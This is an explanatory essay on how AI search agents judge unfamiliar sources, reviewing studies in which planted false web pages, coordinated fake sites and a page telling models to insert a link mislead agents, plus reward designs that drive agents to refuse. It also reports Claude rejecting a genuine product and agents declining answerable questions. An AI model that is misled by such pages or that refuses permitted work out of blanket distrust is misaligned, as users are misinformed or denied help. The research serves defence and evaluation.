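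### Estimating truth and reliability together

An agent that has many answers from many sites can estimate which sites are reliable without knowing any of the correct answers. It judges a site by whether its answers seem correct, which in turn depends on how reliable the sites giving those answers are. An algorithm can handle this circularity by starting from a guess and improving it in rounds.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use this procedure:

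1. Give every site the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and accept the answer with the highest total.
3. Score each site by the share of its answers that match the accepted ones.
4. Set each site's new weight to N × score − 1, where N is the number of sites.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

Here is how it would work with five sites that describe the Tarn 6:

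| Site | Launched | Weight | Warranty | Noise | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 84 kg | 7 years | 41 dB | Poland |
| B | 2023 | 84 kg | 7 years | 41 dB | Poland |
| C | 2023 | 90 kg | 5 years | 38 dB | Italy |
| D | 2021 | 84 kg | 10 years | 45 dB | Italy |
| E | 2022 | 79 kg | 7 years | 35 dB | Italy |

In the first round, the algorithm accepts 2023, 84 kg, 7 years and 41 dB, and puts the factory in Italy by three votes to two. Sites A and B match four of the five accepted answers, so each scores 0.8 and gets a weight of 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. The other three sites match two answers each, so they score 0.4 and get a weight of 1.

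In the second round, Poland has a weight of 6 and Italy 3, so the algorithm changes its answer to Poland. Sites A and B now score 1, while the other sites score 0.2 and get a weight of 0. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. It rejected the majority answer because A and B agreed with the accepted answers on everything else.

Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried a similar idea on a much larger scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, using 2.8 billion statements collected from more than two billion web pages. Each statement gave one attribute of a person, place or thing, such as Barack Obama's nationality. A simple version of their method starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each statement is to be true, sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and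 repeats these two steps.

Their full model also estimates whether the software read each page correctly. Reading errors were far more common than false statements on the pages, so without this step an accurate site could get a bad score for things it never published. Current agents also misread pages, so this step is still useful.

The researchers estimated the trustworthiness of 5.6 million websites. To check the results, they randomly picked 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and examined ten statements from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films mainly stated that the films were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found good sites that a ranking by links would have missed. All 15 gossip sites on a published list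 scored in the bottom half for trustworthiness, although 14 of them were in the top 15% for PageRank.

This is encouraging for obscure sites, but the 100 sites checked all had high scores, so the check doesn't show how many good sites got low ones. New sites would also have been hard to score, since the software found fewer than five statements on 74% of pages.

Hwang and colleagues built a system that applies the idea to language models. For each source, a model answers the question using only that source's documents. The system discards answers that the documents don't support and groups answers that mean the same thing before it counts votes. To save time, it consults only the four most reliable sources that have something relevant. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine and reduced accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. However,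 a new source without a good reliability score would rarely be among the four.

In one example, the system was asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Two sources gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017. The system had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the third at 0.89, so it correctly answered November 2017.

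The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X by checking their claims against Google News. They compared the estimates with verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and for the X account with their own checks on fact-checking sites:

| Source | Estimated share of true claims | Share judged true by checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
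| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These estimates are good, but the conditions were favourable. Google News may have returned fact-checkers' own articles about some of the claims. The system judged only 80% of the X account's claims correctly, compared with at least 93% for the politicians, because fewer sources had covered the account's recent posts. Hwang and colleagues also say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to compare a claim with.

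### How a coordinated group defeats agreement

Another possible explanation for the table of heat pump sites is that one person owns sites A and B and made up all ten answers. The votes, scores and weights would be the same, so the algorithm would rate two fake sites as perfectly reliable.

The algorithm gives sites higher scores when they agree, so a group of sites can raise its scores by coordinating. This works best on obscure subjects, where there are few honest sites and they make different mistakes. Once the group has high scores, it can also outvote the honest sites on questions where they agree with each other.

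Hwang and colleagues tested nine sources, one to seven of which were adversaries that gave true information only 10% of the time. Simple majority voting got much worse once there were more than four adversaries, while the weighted system still performed well. Presumably the adversaries' false answers often differed. If all seven had given the same false answer to every question, they would have won every vote and scored 1, and the two honest sources would have scored 0.

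Dong and colleagues assumed that sources were independent, though they acknowledged that some websites copy data from others and that methods for detecting copies could not yet handle billions of sources. An agent with twenty search results has a much easier job. It can group the sites that share an owner, the same text or an unusual error, and count each group as one source.

Starting with some known answers also helps. When Dong and colleagues set the initial scores with facts from Freebase, a large public database, the average squared error of their main model's estimates fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the correct answers used to test the model, so the measured gain may be too large. For the heat pump, the agent could look up the factory's address in the company register before scoring any source. A deceiver like the clinic with 40 correct details could still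 pass this check.

### One false page among thousands

Algorithms like these need several sources to compare, but an agent doing ordinary research has to decide for itself to look for a second source. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do this. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and designed about 43% of the sites to have low credibility. They also removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, so the agents had to rely on what they read.

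Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions ten times each, under two conditions. The search engine returned ordinary results in one condition, and in the other the researchers put a single plausible but false article at the top of the model's first search. The true articles were still available, and the model could search or read up to 100 times.

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with the planted page |
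|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The two smallest models got almost nothing right in either condition.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted page gave $8.7 million, with the explanation that the lower figure came from an early draft. GPT-4o read only the planted page and gave the false figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still chose the false figure.

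In Bovens and Hartmann's model, if the two figures start out equally likely and the agent knows nothing about any of the sites, the figure supported by four independent reports against one has a 0.96 probability of being true.

The agents hardly reacted to the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the planted page. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. They already had instructions to be sceptical and to compare several sources, so a general reminder wasn't enough.

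Shah and Ozgur also gave 50 of the questions to people using the same search tool. They were right 98% of the time with ordinary results and 93% with the planted page. Since 93% of 50 is 46.5, the figure probably combines several people's answers. All the questions came from one world, and people may have remembered some answers because each question came up in both conditions. This shows that a careful reader can solve the questions, but it's weak evidence about how much better people are than models.

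All six models are now out of date. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treated the top result as the best evidence. They didn't try putting the false page lower down, but two later studies with newer models did.

### How newer agents respond

Zhu, Li and colleagues tested agents that spend a long time searching and then write a report (*Is Deep Research Reliable?*, 2026). They used two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models, on 100 research tasks. When the researchers planted no misleading documents in the search results, no report reached the false conclusions they had chosen. When they planted one, 54.7% of reports did. The figure rose only to 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five.

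A document's place in the search results made almost no difference. Its timing mattered much more:

| When the misleading documents appeared | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Before the research began | 40.5% |
| During the research | 44.2% |
| Just before the agent wrote the report | 85.5% |

An agent that finds a document early may come across evidence against it later, but it has less chance to do so with a document it finds near the end of its search. It should therefore be wary of late discoveries and search again before relying on one.

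A document's format and attributed source also influenced the agents. They adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the document looked like a research paper and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. They also adopted it more often when the document was attributed to a prestigious institution (61.0%) than to an obscure one (46.2%).

The models could recognise these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept only those that five models had each judged misleading when asked to check them with a search tool. Three of these models also powered the research agents. An agent therefore needs to check important documents as a separate task, because it may not check them in the middle of a long project.

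Google's Gemini Deep Research made the same kind of mistake, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. An agent has some reason to trust files that its user provides, so these figures may overstate the risk from web pages.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between models. It tested 13 models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, adding pages that promoted a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what those pages promoted, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%.

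More searching did not reliably protect the models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question and was misled in 9.1% of the cases, while GPT-5.4-mini searched 1.4 times. Chen and colleagues think that the GPT models relied more on prior knowledge. Such reliance would help against a false page about a familiar subject, but it could also make a model ignore a good new source.

In the researchers' tests, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted product in 39% of cases when one page supported it, 55% when two different sources did and 77% when three did. Repeating a single source made little difference, unlike in *Whose Facts Win?*. A page's rank also made little difference. Responding to the number of apparent sources is better than counting copies, but all three sources were fake, and the model did not establish that they were independent.

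### Instructions and second checks

Telling an agent to look for independent evidence makes it reach fewer false conclusions, but still too many. Zhu and colleagues instructed DeerFlow to treat what it found as unverified until primary sources or independent evidence supported it. Depending on the model, this reduced the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76% to 37–57%. Chen and colleagues tried a similar instruction on three models, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%.

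Zhu and colleagues also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Combined with the instruction, this cut the rate to 15% for the best of three models, but the rate for the worst was 62%, higher than with either measure alone. The second agent searched the same documents as the first, so it could find the misleading ones again and count them as confirmation. A second check is more useful if it uses a different kind of source, such as a public register or the original data.

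Strong resistance to planted pages can also lead a model to reject genuine products. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked two models for help with ten tasks in OpenClaw, a real AI assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. With only genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or the idea of using a skill. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to all ten requests. When three planted pages recommended a skill that did not exist, Claude always refused, while GPT-5.4-mini always told the user to install it.

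## Deciding how far to rely on a source and what to tell the user

How sure an agent needs to be about a source depends on how much harm would come from wrongly trusting or rejecting it. For example, refusing to recommend a genuine add-on may waste the user's afternoon, while installing a malicious one could expose the user's passwords.

Suppose that relying on a claim gains the user B if the claim is true and loses L if it is false. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the average gain from relying on it is:

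p × B − (1 − p) × L

This is better than ignoring the claim only when p is greater than L/(L + B).

An unrated website about a small seaside town might list a restaurant's opening hours, sell walking boots, and have a page on travel sickness that gives a dose for children. The values below are invented.

| Decision | Gain if the site is right | Loss if it is wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the restaurant | £20 | £5 | 0.20 |
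| Buy the boots, which cost £10 less than at a familiar shop | £10 | £90 | 0.90 |
| Give a child the dose | £5, for saving a call to a pharmacist | £100,000 | 0.99995 |

If the agent thinks the site has an 80% chance of being right in each case, it should send the user to the restaurant but not buy the boots or tell the parent the dose. Any reasonable price on the child's health leads to the same decision, though setting one is crude. No unfamiliar page could reach the threshold for the dose, so the agent should use the medicine's official leaflet or send the parent to a pharmacist.

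The way the user acts can change the threshold. If the user pays for the boots with a card that refunds fraud victims, the loss might fall from £90 to £10 of inconvenience. The threshold then drops to 0.50, and buying from the site becomes reasonable.

The formula also needs a realistic value of p. Models stayed confident when planted pages misled them, so a developer shouldn't use a model's stated confidence as p without testing it first.

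### When another search is worth the cost

A further check is useful only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the agent can look up the boot shop's owner in a company register, where 90% of honest shops and 20% of fake ones would pass. A pass would raise the probability that the shop is honest from 0.80 to 0.72/0.76, or about 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.90. Buying only after a pass gains the user 0.72 × £10 − 0.04 × £90, or £3.60 on average. The check is worth doing if the fees and the value of the time it takes total less than that.

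If half of the fake shops would pass, a pass would raise the probability only to 0.88. The agent would refuse to buy whether or not the shop passed, so the check would be useless.

In the restaurant example, a perfect check would prevent a wasted walk, valued at £5, one time in five, so it is worth at most £1. It makes sense to look quickly at the restaurant's own website, but not to investigate at length.

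### Between belief and rejection

The agent can also pass on a claim with a caveat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. If the outcomes scored 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3, hedging would be better than silence when p is above 0.56, and a plain statement would be better than hedging when p is above 0.91. But a hedge reduces the harm of a wrong answer only if the user acts differently because of it, and a tired parent may skip the caveat and use the dose.

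There are several ways to be cautious, and an agent can combine them:

| Response | When it fits | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute the claim | The source has a motive the user should know about | "The installer says bills fell by 40%. She sells the pump." |
| State what was checked | The agent has some evidence but also gaps | "The company register lists this firm. I found no reviews outside its own site." |
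| Give the rival account | Sources conflict and neither is clearly right | "A hydrologist posted 2.9 metres this morning. The council's page says 2.1, but it's a week old." |
| Ask the user | The choice depends on how much risk the user accepts | "This shop is £10 cheaper, but I can't tell who owns it. Would you rather use one you know?" |
| Take a reversible step | Waiting is costly and the user can cancel later | "I've reserved the room with free cancellation until Friday, so there's time to check the owner." |
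| Abstain | A mistake could do serious harm | "I haven't found a dose I can rely on. Please check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist." |

The agent should usually search for missing information before asking the user for it. In April 2026, Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 in its own apps, published in *System Prompts*, were to use a tool that could supply the information before asking. OpenAI likewise wants its models to check the context and trusted outside sources first.

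A caveat should specify which source is doubtful and why. A user who reads "If my sources are correct", one of OpenAI's sample phrases, learns only that something may be wrong.

Warnings can also mislead. If an agent added "this site has no reliability rating" to every unrated page, many users would take it as a mark against the site. But raters cover so few sites that the warning would appear on most pages, and a beekeepers' association would get the same warning as a fake clinic. Users might come to distrust every small site, or stop reading the warnings. OpenAI similarly says that agents that keep asking for permission could train users to approve everything.

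A fairer caveat would be, "I found no outside coverage of this club, which is normal for a club its size." The agent could leave out the caveat when giving the restaurant's opening hours. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. Anthropic told Claude to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer.

### What developers ask of their models

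OpenAI's strictest relevant rule is that, by default, its models must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. If an agent knows that a clinic wrote its only favourable review itself, recommending the clinic without saying so would arguably break this rule.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only explicit instructions can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. But the October 2025 version of the Model Spec lists expressing uncertainty as a guideline, and context can override a guideline without an explicit instruction. A developer who asks for short, confident answers could therefore lose useful caveats without meaning to.

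On disputed topics, OpenAI wants models to describe the significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources, and to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Anthropic suggested that Claude give a fair and accurate overview of existing positions when users ask for its opinion on political controversies. Both rules are sensible, but a model can't follow OpenAI's unless it can already recognise a reliable source. Giving weight to acceptance also puts a new source at a disadvantage when it is right but nobody has recognised that yet.

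According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when a user asks a question that assumes a dubious page is true.

These documents describe what developers want, but models don't always comply. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a target and says its production models do not yet fully match it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published guidelines and found consistent gaps. The audit used other models as judges, so some of the gaps may be errors in judging.

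### Believing a page and obeying it

In a passage about instructions, OpenAI also writes that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". Retrieved text has no authority by default, so the model should treat any commands in it as information. The passage does not cover facts, and web search would be useless if it did.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page tells language models to include a particular link in their answers. The model should leave the link out. It could still use the opening hours listed on the page if it had reason to believe them, although commands aimed at AI systems should make it more suspicious of the publisher.

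An agent that refuses to follow instructions on web pages can still be misled by false statements on them. Germain's hot-dog post didn't need instructions to fool chatbots, because they accepted its made-up ranking as true.

Some pages combine a claim with a request. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a tax credit and gives their income and social security number. The model finds a page that offers instant verification at a web address containing both numbers. OpenAI wants the model to keep searching, because opening the address could expose the user's private data. The agent doesn't need to work out whether the page is honest, because the possible harm is large and official resources offer the same help.

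A user can give a page authority by asking the agent to follow it, but that authority has limits. If an instruction for staff to disable two-factor authentication suddenly appears on a company's internal wiki, OpenAI wants the model to check with the user before following it, since someone may have tampered with the page.

### Whether citations and labels help readers

On its help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, Anthropic advises users to review the sources Claude cites. This is good advice, but *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rarely follow it. The paper also cites earlier research which found that more citations make an answer seem more credible, whether or not the citations support it.

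Seo and colleagues put 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from five companies, then compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the answer distorted its source or made a claim that the source did not contain. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

Models that did well at choosing suitable sources often did badly at representing them accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources for 30.1% and misrepresented them in 12.3%. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of responses had at least one citation that failed on one of these measures or on a third, whether the page's purpose suited the question.

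A correct answer can come with poor citations. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, but Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that mostly did not support what the models had written.

The figure for distorted sources is more relevant here than the figure for unsuitable ones. The researchers judged suitability from a fixed grid of subjects and source types, so a specialist's medical blog would fail however good it was. GPT-4o-mini made the classifications and agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses. They consider their failure rates conservative because forums were especially likely to block retrieval.

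The evidence from news readers on credibility labels is discouraging, though labels could help more than citations because they spare readers the work of investigating a source. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), Aslett and colleagues randomly encouraged some of more than 3,000 Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension. On average, the labels did not measurably improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their belief in false claims. The people who had read the most unreliable news showed signs of improvement.

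Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged headlines without warnings to be more accurate. An agent that warns about one source may likewise lead users to think it has checked the others.

NewsGuard (2026) announced an extension that adds labels to ChatGPT and Gemini, such as a score of 15 out of 100 for the Russian state news agency TASS, but gave no evidence that the labels help readers judge answers. The extension has detailed labels for about 13,000 sites, so it will seldom help with a new site.

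None of this research tested a short, specific caveat in a chatbot's answer, such as "the clinic wrote this review". Such a caveat seems more likely to help than a score, because it gives the user a reason and appears next to the claim, but that is a guess.

### Whether newcomers deserve an allowance

An AI assistant that wrongly rejects a new journal may repeat the mistake for millions of users, whereas if a thousand librarians each decide whether to stock it, some will probably take it. A strict list of approved sites would shut out every newcomer. OpenAI recognises a related danger when it tells its models not to avoid topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", may shut out some viewpoints.

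AI answers do cite small publishers. Blogs and social media supplied 29% of the citations that Seo and colleagues examined, and companies another 21%. But these figures don't show how many of the sources were new.

The best argument for giving new sources a deliberate allowance is that finding a good one helps many later users. Suppose it costs £2 to check 20 statements from a new local newsroom, which has a 30% chance of being good. If a good newsroom would make 500 later answers worth 5p more each, the check has an expected benefit of £7.50. A developer should pay for it, although a user with one question would gain too little to justify the cost.

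One objection to favouring new publishers is that users ask for the best available answer and haven't agreed to help test them. OpenAI also forbids its models from pursuing goals of their own and counts selective emphasis as a way of steering users. A model that quietly favoured new publishers to improve the media market could break both rules.

Deceivers would also exploit an allowance for new sources. If an agent reserved a place for new domains, and 100 honest newcomers and 900 spam sites competed for it, a random choice would pick spam nine times out of ten. Chatbots already recommend some fake shops without such an allowance.

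The allowance for unfamiliar sources should therefore be extra checking, and their claims should still meet the same threshold as anyone else's. A developer who reserves a place for these sources could limit each verified owner to one entry and pay for the extra checks. For drug doses, the developer should reserve no place for them.

This would have to happen largely in the search system. Seo and colleagues found that differences between companies explained 96% of the variation between models in how suitable their sources were. With only ten models, the study can't fully separate the effect of a company's search engine from that of its other design choices. But a model can't assess a new outlet fairly if the search never returns its pages.

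## Training a model to judge unfamiliar sources

When a search does return a new outlet's page, the model's training affects how it treats the page. One way to improve the model's judgement is to train it on thousands of articles from rated sites until it reproduces the ratings. But it may only learn to recognise those sites, as McElroy and colleagues' classifier could have done, which would not help it judge a new one.

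### Learning the names instead of the judgement

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues measured this problem in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021). They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify news articles as reliable or unreliable from the title and text. Each article had the same label as its site. When they split the articles randomly between training and testing, so that the same sites appeared in both, the model was right 97% of the time. When they kept whole sites out of training, its accuracy on those sites averaged 80%, ranging from below 60% to above 90% depending on which sites they held out. Guessing would have scored 50%.

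The researchers then shuffled the labels between sites, so that the labels no longer indicated reliability. The model still scored 95% with the random split. It could only have done this by recognising each site and memorising its label.

The model was given only the title and text, so withholding a site's name is not enough. Testing on publishers left out of training exposes the problem and lets a developer keep the version of a model that does best on unseen sites. To change what the model learns, the developer also has to make a site's identity useless as a clue. One proposal that might achieve this is to train on a few articles from each of many sites, all rewritten in one style. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a model to reduce the differences between sites, but saw no significant improvement in early experiments.

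Even the 80% may be too high for new sites. The model did best on held-out sites that resembled training sites with the same label, and Zhou and colleagues expect new unreliable sites to differ from old ones. *Yesterday's News* (2024) found that publishers were harder to classify when they went against expectations, such as unreliable publishers that printed mostly factual articles, as a careful deceiver would.

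Labeling each article by its site's rating also teaches the model some errors. In 2018 the Daily Mail accurately reported that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The BBC ran a similar story, but the Daily Mail's version was labeled unreliable in the data because of the site's low rating.

### Training on credibility labels

A developer can instead supply credibility ratings and train the model only to use them. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024), Pan, Cao and colleagues labelled each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility. They had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used the labels to reach the known correct answer, then trained small models on these explanations.

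Pan and colleagues tested the models on 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. In the hardest version, three-quarters of the documents were fake articles that language models had written, all labelled as having low credibility. Mistral 7B answered 20% of the questions correctly without labels and 32% with labels in the prompt. The version that the researchers had trained answered 61% correctly.

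The labels in the training data recorded how closely a document matched the question, not how reliable it was. The models learned to follow these labels, and after training they also followed labels about sources. This transfer is useful, but a model trained this way would presumably follow a wrong label as readily as a correct one.

Discarding documents with low credibility labels did worse than training a model to use the labels. According to Pan and colleagues, this is because the labels are imprecise, so useful documents get thrown out. However, most of the models in that comparison had no equivalent training. The fairest comparison is with a Llama 2 7B trained on the same questions without labels. On the fake news test, it scored 41% when it discarded documents, against 44% for the model trained to use labels. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the scores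 were 35% and 51%.

When the researchers replaced the automatic labels with correct ones, the trained Llama model's average score on three sets of questions rose from 47% to 61%. But they could only do this because they knew which documents contained the answers, just as they knew which news articles were fake.

Nobody has that knowledge about a new source. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids manual labels by estimating a document's credibility from its agreement with other documents. Like other methods based on agreement, this can reward coordinated groups and penalise news that only one source reports. A developer could also add a fourth label, "unknown", and train on both true and false documents that carry it, so that the model learns to look for other evidence, though this too is only a proposal.

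### Training away the effect of repetition

Some training methods need no labels for sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that repeating a table could overturn a model's preference for a government source. They reduced this effect with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

The teacher was a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B, and the student was the same model with some adjustable weights added. The teacher answered questions about two conflicting tables without any repetition. The student saw the same tables, both with and without one of them repeated, and had to match the teacher's answer each time. Training minimised this loss:

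loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × KL(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match. Suppose the teacher assigns a registry's answer a probability of 70%. The student also assigns it 70% when nothing is repeated, but only 40% when the rival table appears twice. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.8 × 0.184, so the loss is 0.147. If training raises the 40% to 65%, the loss falls to about 0.005.

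The researchers trained the student on 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional entities, with only newspapers and private individuals as sources. They then tested it on 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
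| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

In the first comparison, the student model's repetition bias fell by 79.2%, and it kept 72.5% of its original preference. It had never seen either type of source in training, so it had learned something more general than a list of names.

These figures also depend on a prompt that told the trained model to consider credibility. The test covered one small model choosing between two answers, and the researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked there. The method preserves whatever preferences the teacher had, including bad ones. It may also go too far, because two users with separate copies of a table ended up with nearly the same influence as two users named above a single table, whereas on the web a second user might be offering independent evidence.

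### Balancing which source has the better item

Training can also create a preference for a name. Song and colleagues showed this with the invented shops described earlier, such as Kelto and Varnis. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The better product was always the one that met more of the user's requirements. The researchers varied only how often the better product came from a chosen shop, then tested the models on equally good products.

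| Training pairs in which the chosen shop had the better product | How often models later picked that shop |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |

Training on balanced pairs also removed the models' existing preference for Amazon. Before training, they picked Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training, they picked it 50% to 52% of the time.

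A developer who trains a model to judge sources should balance the source names in the training data, so that "Institute" appears on as many false pages as true ones. But evidence the model should learn to rely on, such as a company register's confirmation that a publisher exists, should remain a sign of honesty in the data.

### Learning which documents to believe

Models may learn to believe some sources more than others without anyone trying to teach them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with Pythia, a family of small open models:

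1. They created two "sources", each just a random string of six characters. Each source made statements linking an invented alias to a famous person, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra.
2. They trained the model on these statements, along with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted what the reliable source had stated and always contradicted the unreliable one.
3. They trained the model further on new statements from both sources about new aliases, this time without any questions or answers.
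4. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the reliable source had introduced the alias. Because the sources were random strings, this difference had to come from the second step. The difference disappeared when each source was right only half the time.

The effect was small, although it grew with the size of the model and also appeared in Llama 2 7B. It depended on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the person's name came last in the statement. It weakened when the researchers processed more examples at once, but the model's overall performance also declined. The researchers used only toy data, and they have no settled explanation for the effect.

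One result casts doubt on whether models will learn to be cautious about new sources. The researchers included a third source that the model had never seen before the third step. When they asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on statements from this new source than on those from the proven one. When they combined the two rounds of training, it did better on statements from the proven source. They could not explain the first result.

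This experiment concerns what a model absorbs in training, not how it treats a page it has just retrieved. The researchers saw no such effect when they put the statements in the prompt instead. They also warn that a source could appear reliable because it agrees with popular conspiracy theories in the training data.

### Rewards in worlds where the truth is known

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. To reward good judgement, the developer has to know which pages are true. Developers can rarely know this for new sources on the live web, but they know it for every page of an invented web, such as the one in *The Synthetic Web*.

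Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained search agents in something close to this, altered versions of Wikipedia. Some versions contained up to eight reworded copies of a false claim, and others contained copies of a true one. The true and false claims were identical except for the answer, so style was a poor guide. In further versions, the researchers rewrote the evidence to change the right answer, or deleted it so that the agent should decline to answer. They used this reward:

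| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly after finding the original evidence | 1 |
| Declines when the evidence has been deleted | 1 |
| Answers correctly without finding the evidence | 0.25 |
| Declines when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Anything else, such as a wrong answer | −λ |

Once the agent has found the evidence, its threshold for answering is L/(L + B), as before. Here the loss L is λ and the gain B is 1, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Yang and colleagues set λ at 0.1, so the agent should answer whenever it is more than 9% sure. A 90% threshold would require a λ of 9.

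Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers did not work by itself. With eight false copies, an untrained Qwen2.5 7B switched to the false claim on 59% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and this training raised the figure to 69%. The agents rarely searched beyond the copies, so the training had little good behaviour to strengthen. The researchers therefore gave a larger model hints about where the evidence was, had it produce examples of successful searches, and trained the small model on those examples first. That reduced the figure to 47%, and adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 29%.

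The agent learned to keep looking for the original evidence, which is valuable, but it did not learn to judge publishers because it had no information about who published each passage. The false claims were also short and unsupported, unlike those on a carefully planted page. *SOAR* (2026), which trains agents to separate what they remember from what they retrieve, also relies mainly on Wikipedia and leaves malicious misinformation to future work.

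### How trusting nobody can win

A penalty for mistakes can teach an agent to refuse everything. On one puzzle in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a penalty for wrong answers cut a model's errors from 48% to 8%, but the model declined to answer 70% of the time. With a penalty of 5, it always declined. Always declining was reasonable under that reward, since answering was worthwhile only above 83% confidence and the model had originally solved this puzzle 41% of the time.

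Yang and colleagues found that a common step in reinforcement learning can produce the same outcome by accident. Many systems compare the rewards for a group of attempts at the same question and divide the differences by their standard deviation. If three attempts are wrong and three decline, the division gives the wrong attempts a score of −1 and the others +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 0.1 or 10. With this step included, the agent declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 rounds of training.

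The same thing could happen with unfamiliar publishers. Suppose an invented web has 100 pages from new sites, 20 true and 80 false, because the developer wanted the model to practise on plenty of deceivers. A carelessly designed reward gives 1 point for relying on a true page, −1 for relying on a false one and 0 for ignoring a page.

One agent trusts every page, another trusts none, and a third investigates each page. The third loses 0.05 points per investigation and judges 80% of the true pages and 80% of the false ones correctly. It relies on 16 true pages and 16 false ones, so its gains and losses cancel, and the deductions for investigating leave it with a negative score.

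A fairer reward also gives 1 point for ignoring a false page and −1 for ignoring a true one. It weights each true page by 2.5 and each false page by 0.625, so that the two groups count equally in total.

| Agent | Careless reward | Fairer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every new page | −60 | 0 |
| Trusts no new page | 0 | 0 |
| Investigates each page | −5 | 55 |

Under the careless reward, the agent that trusts nobody wins. Under the fairer one, credulity and blanket distrust both earn nothing.

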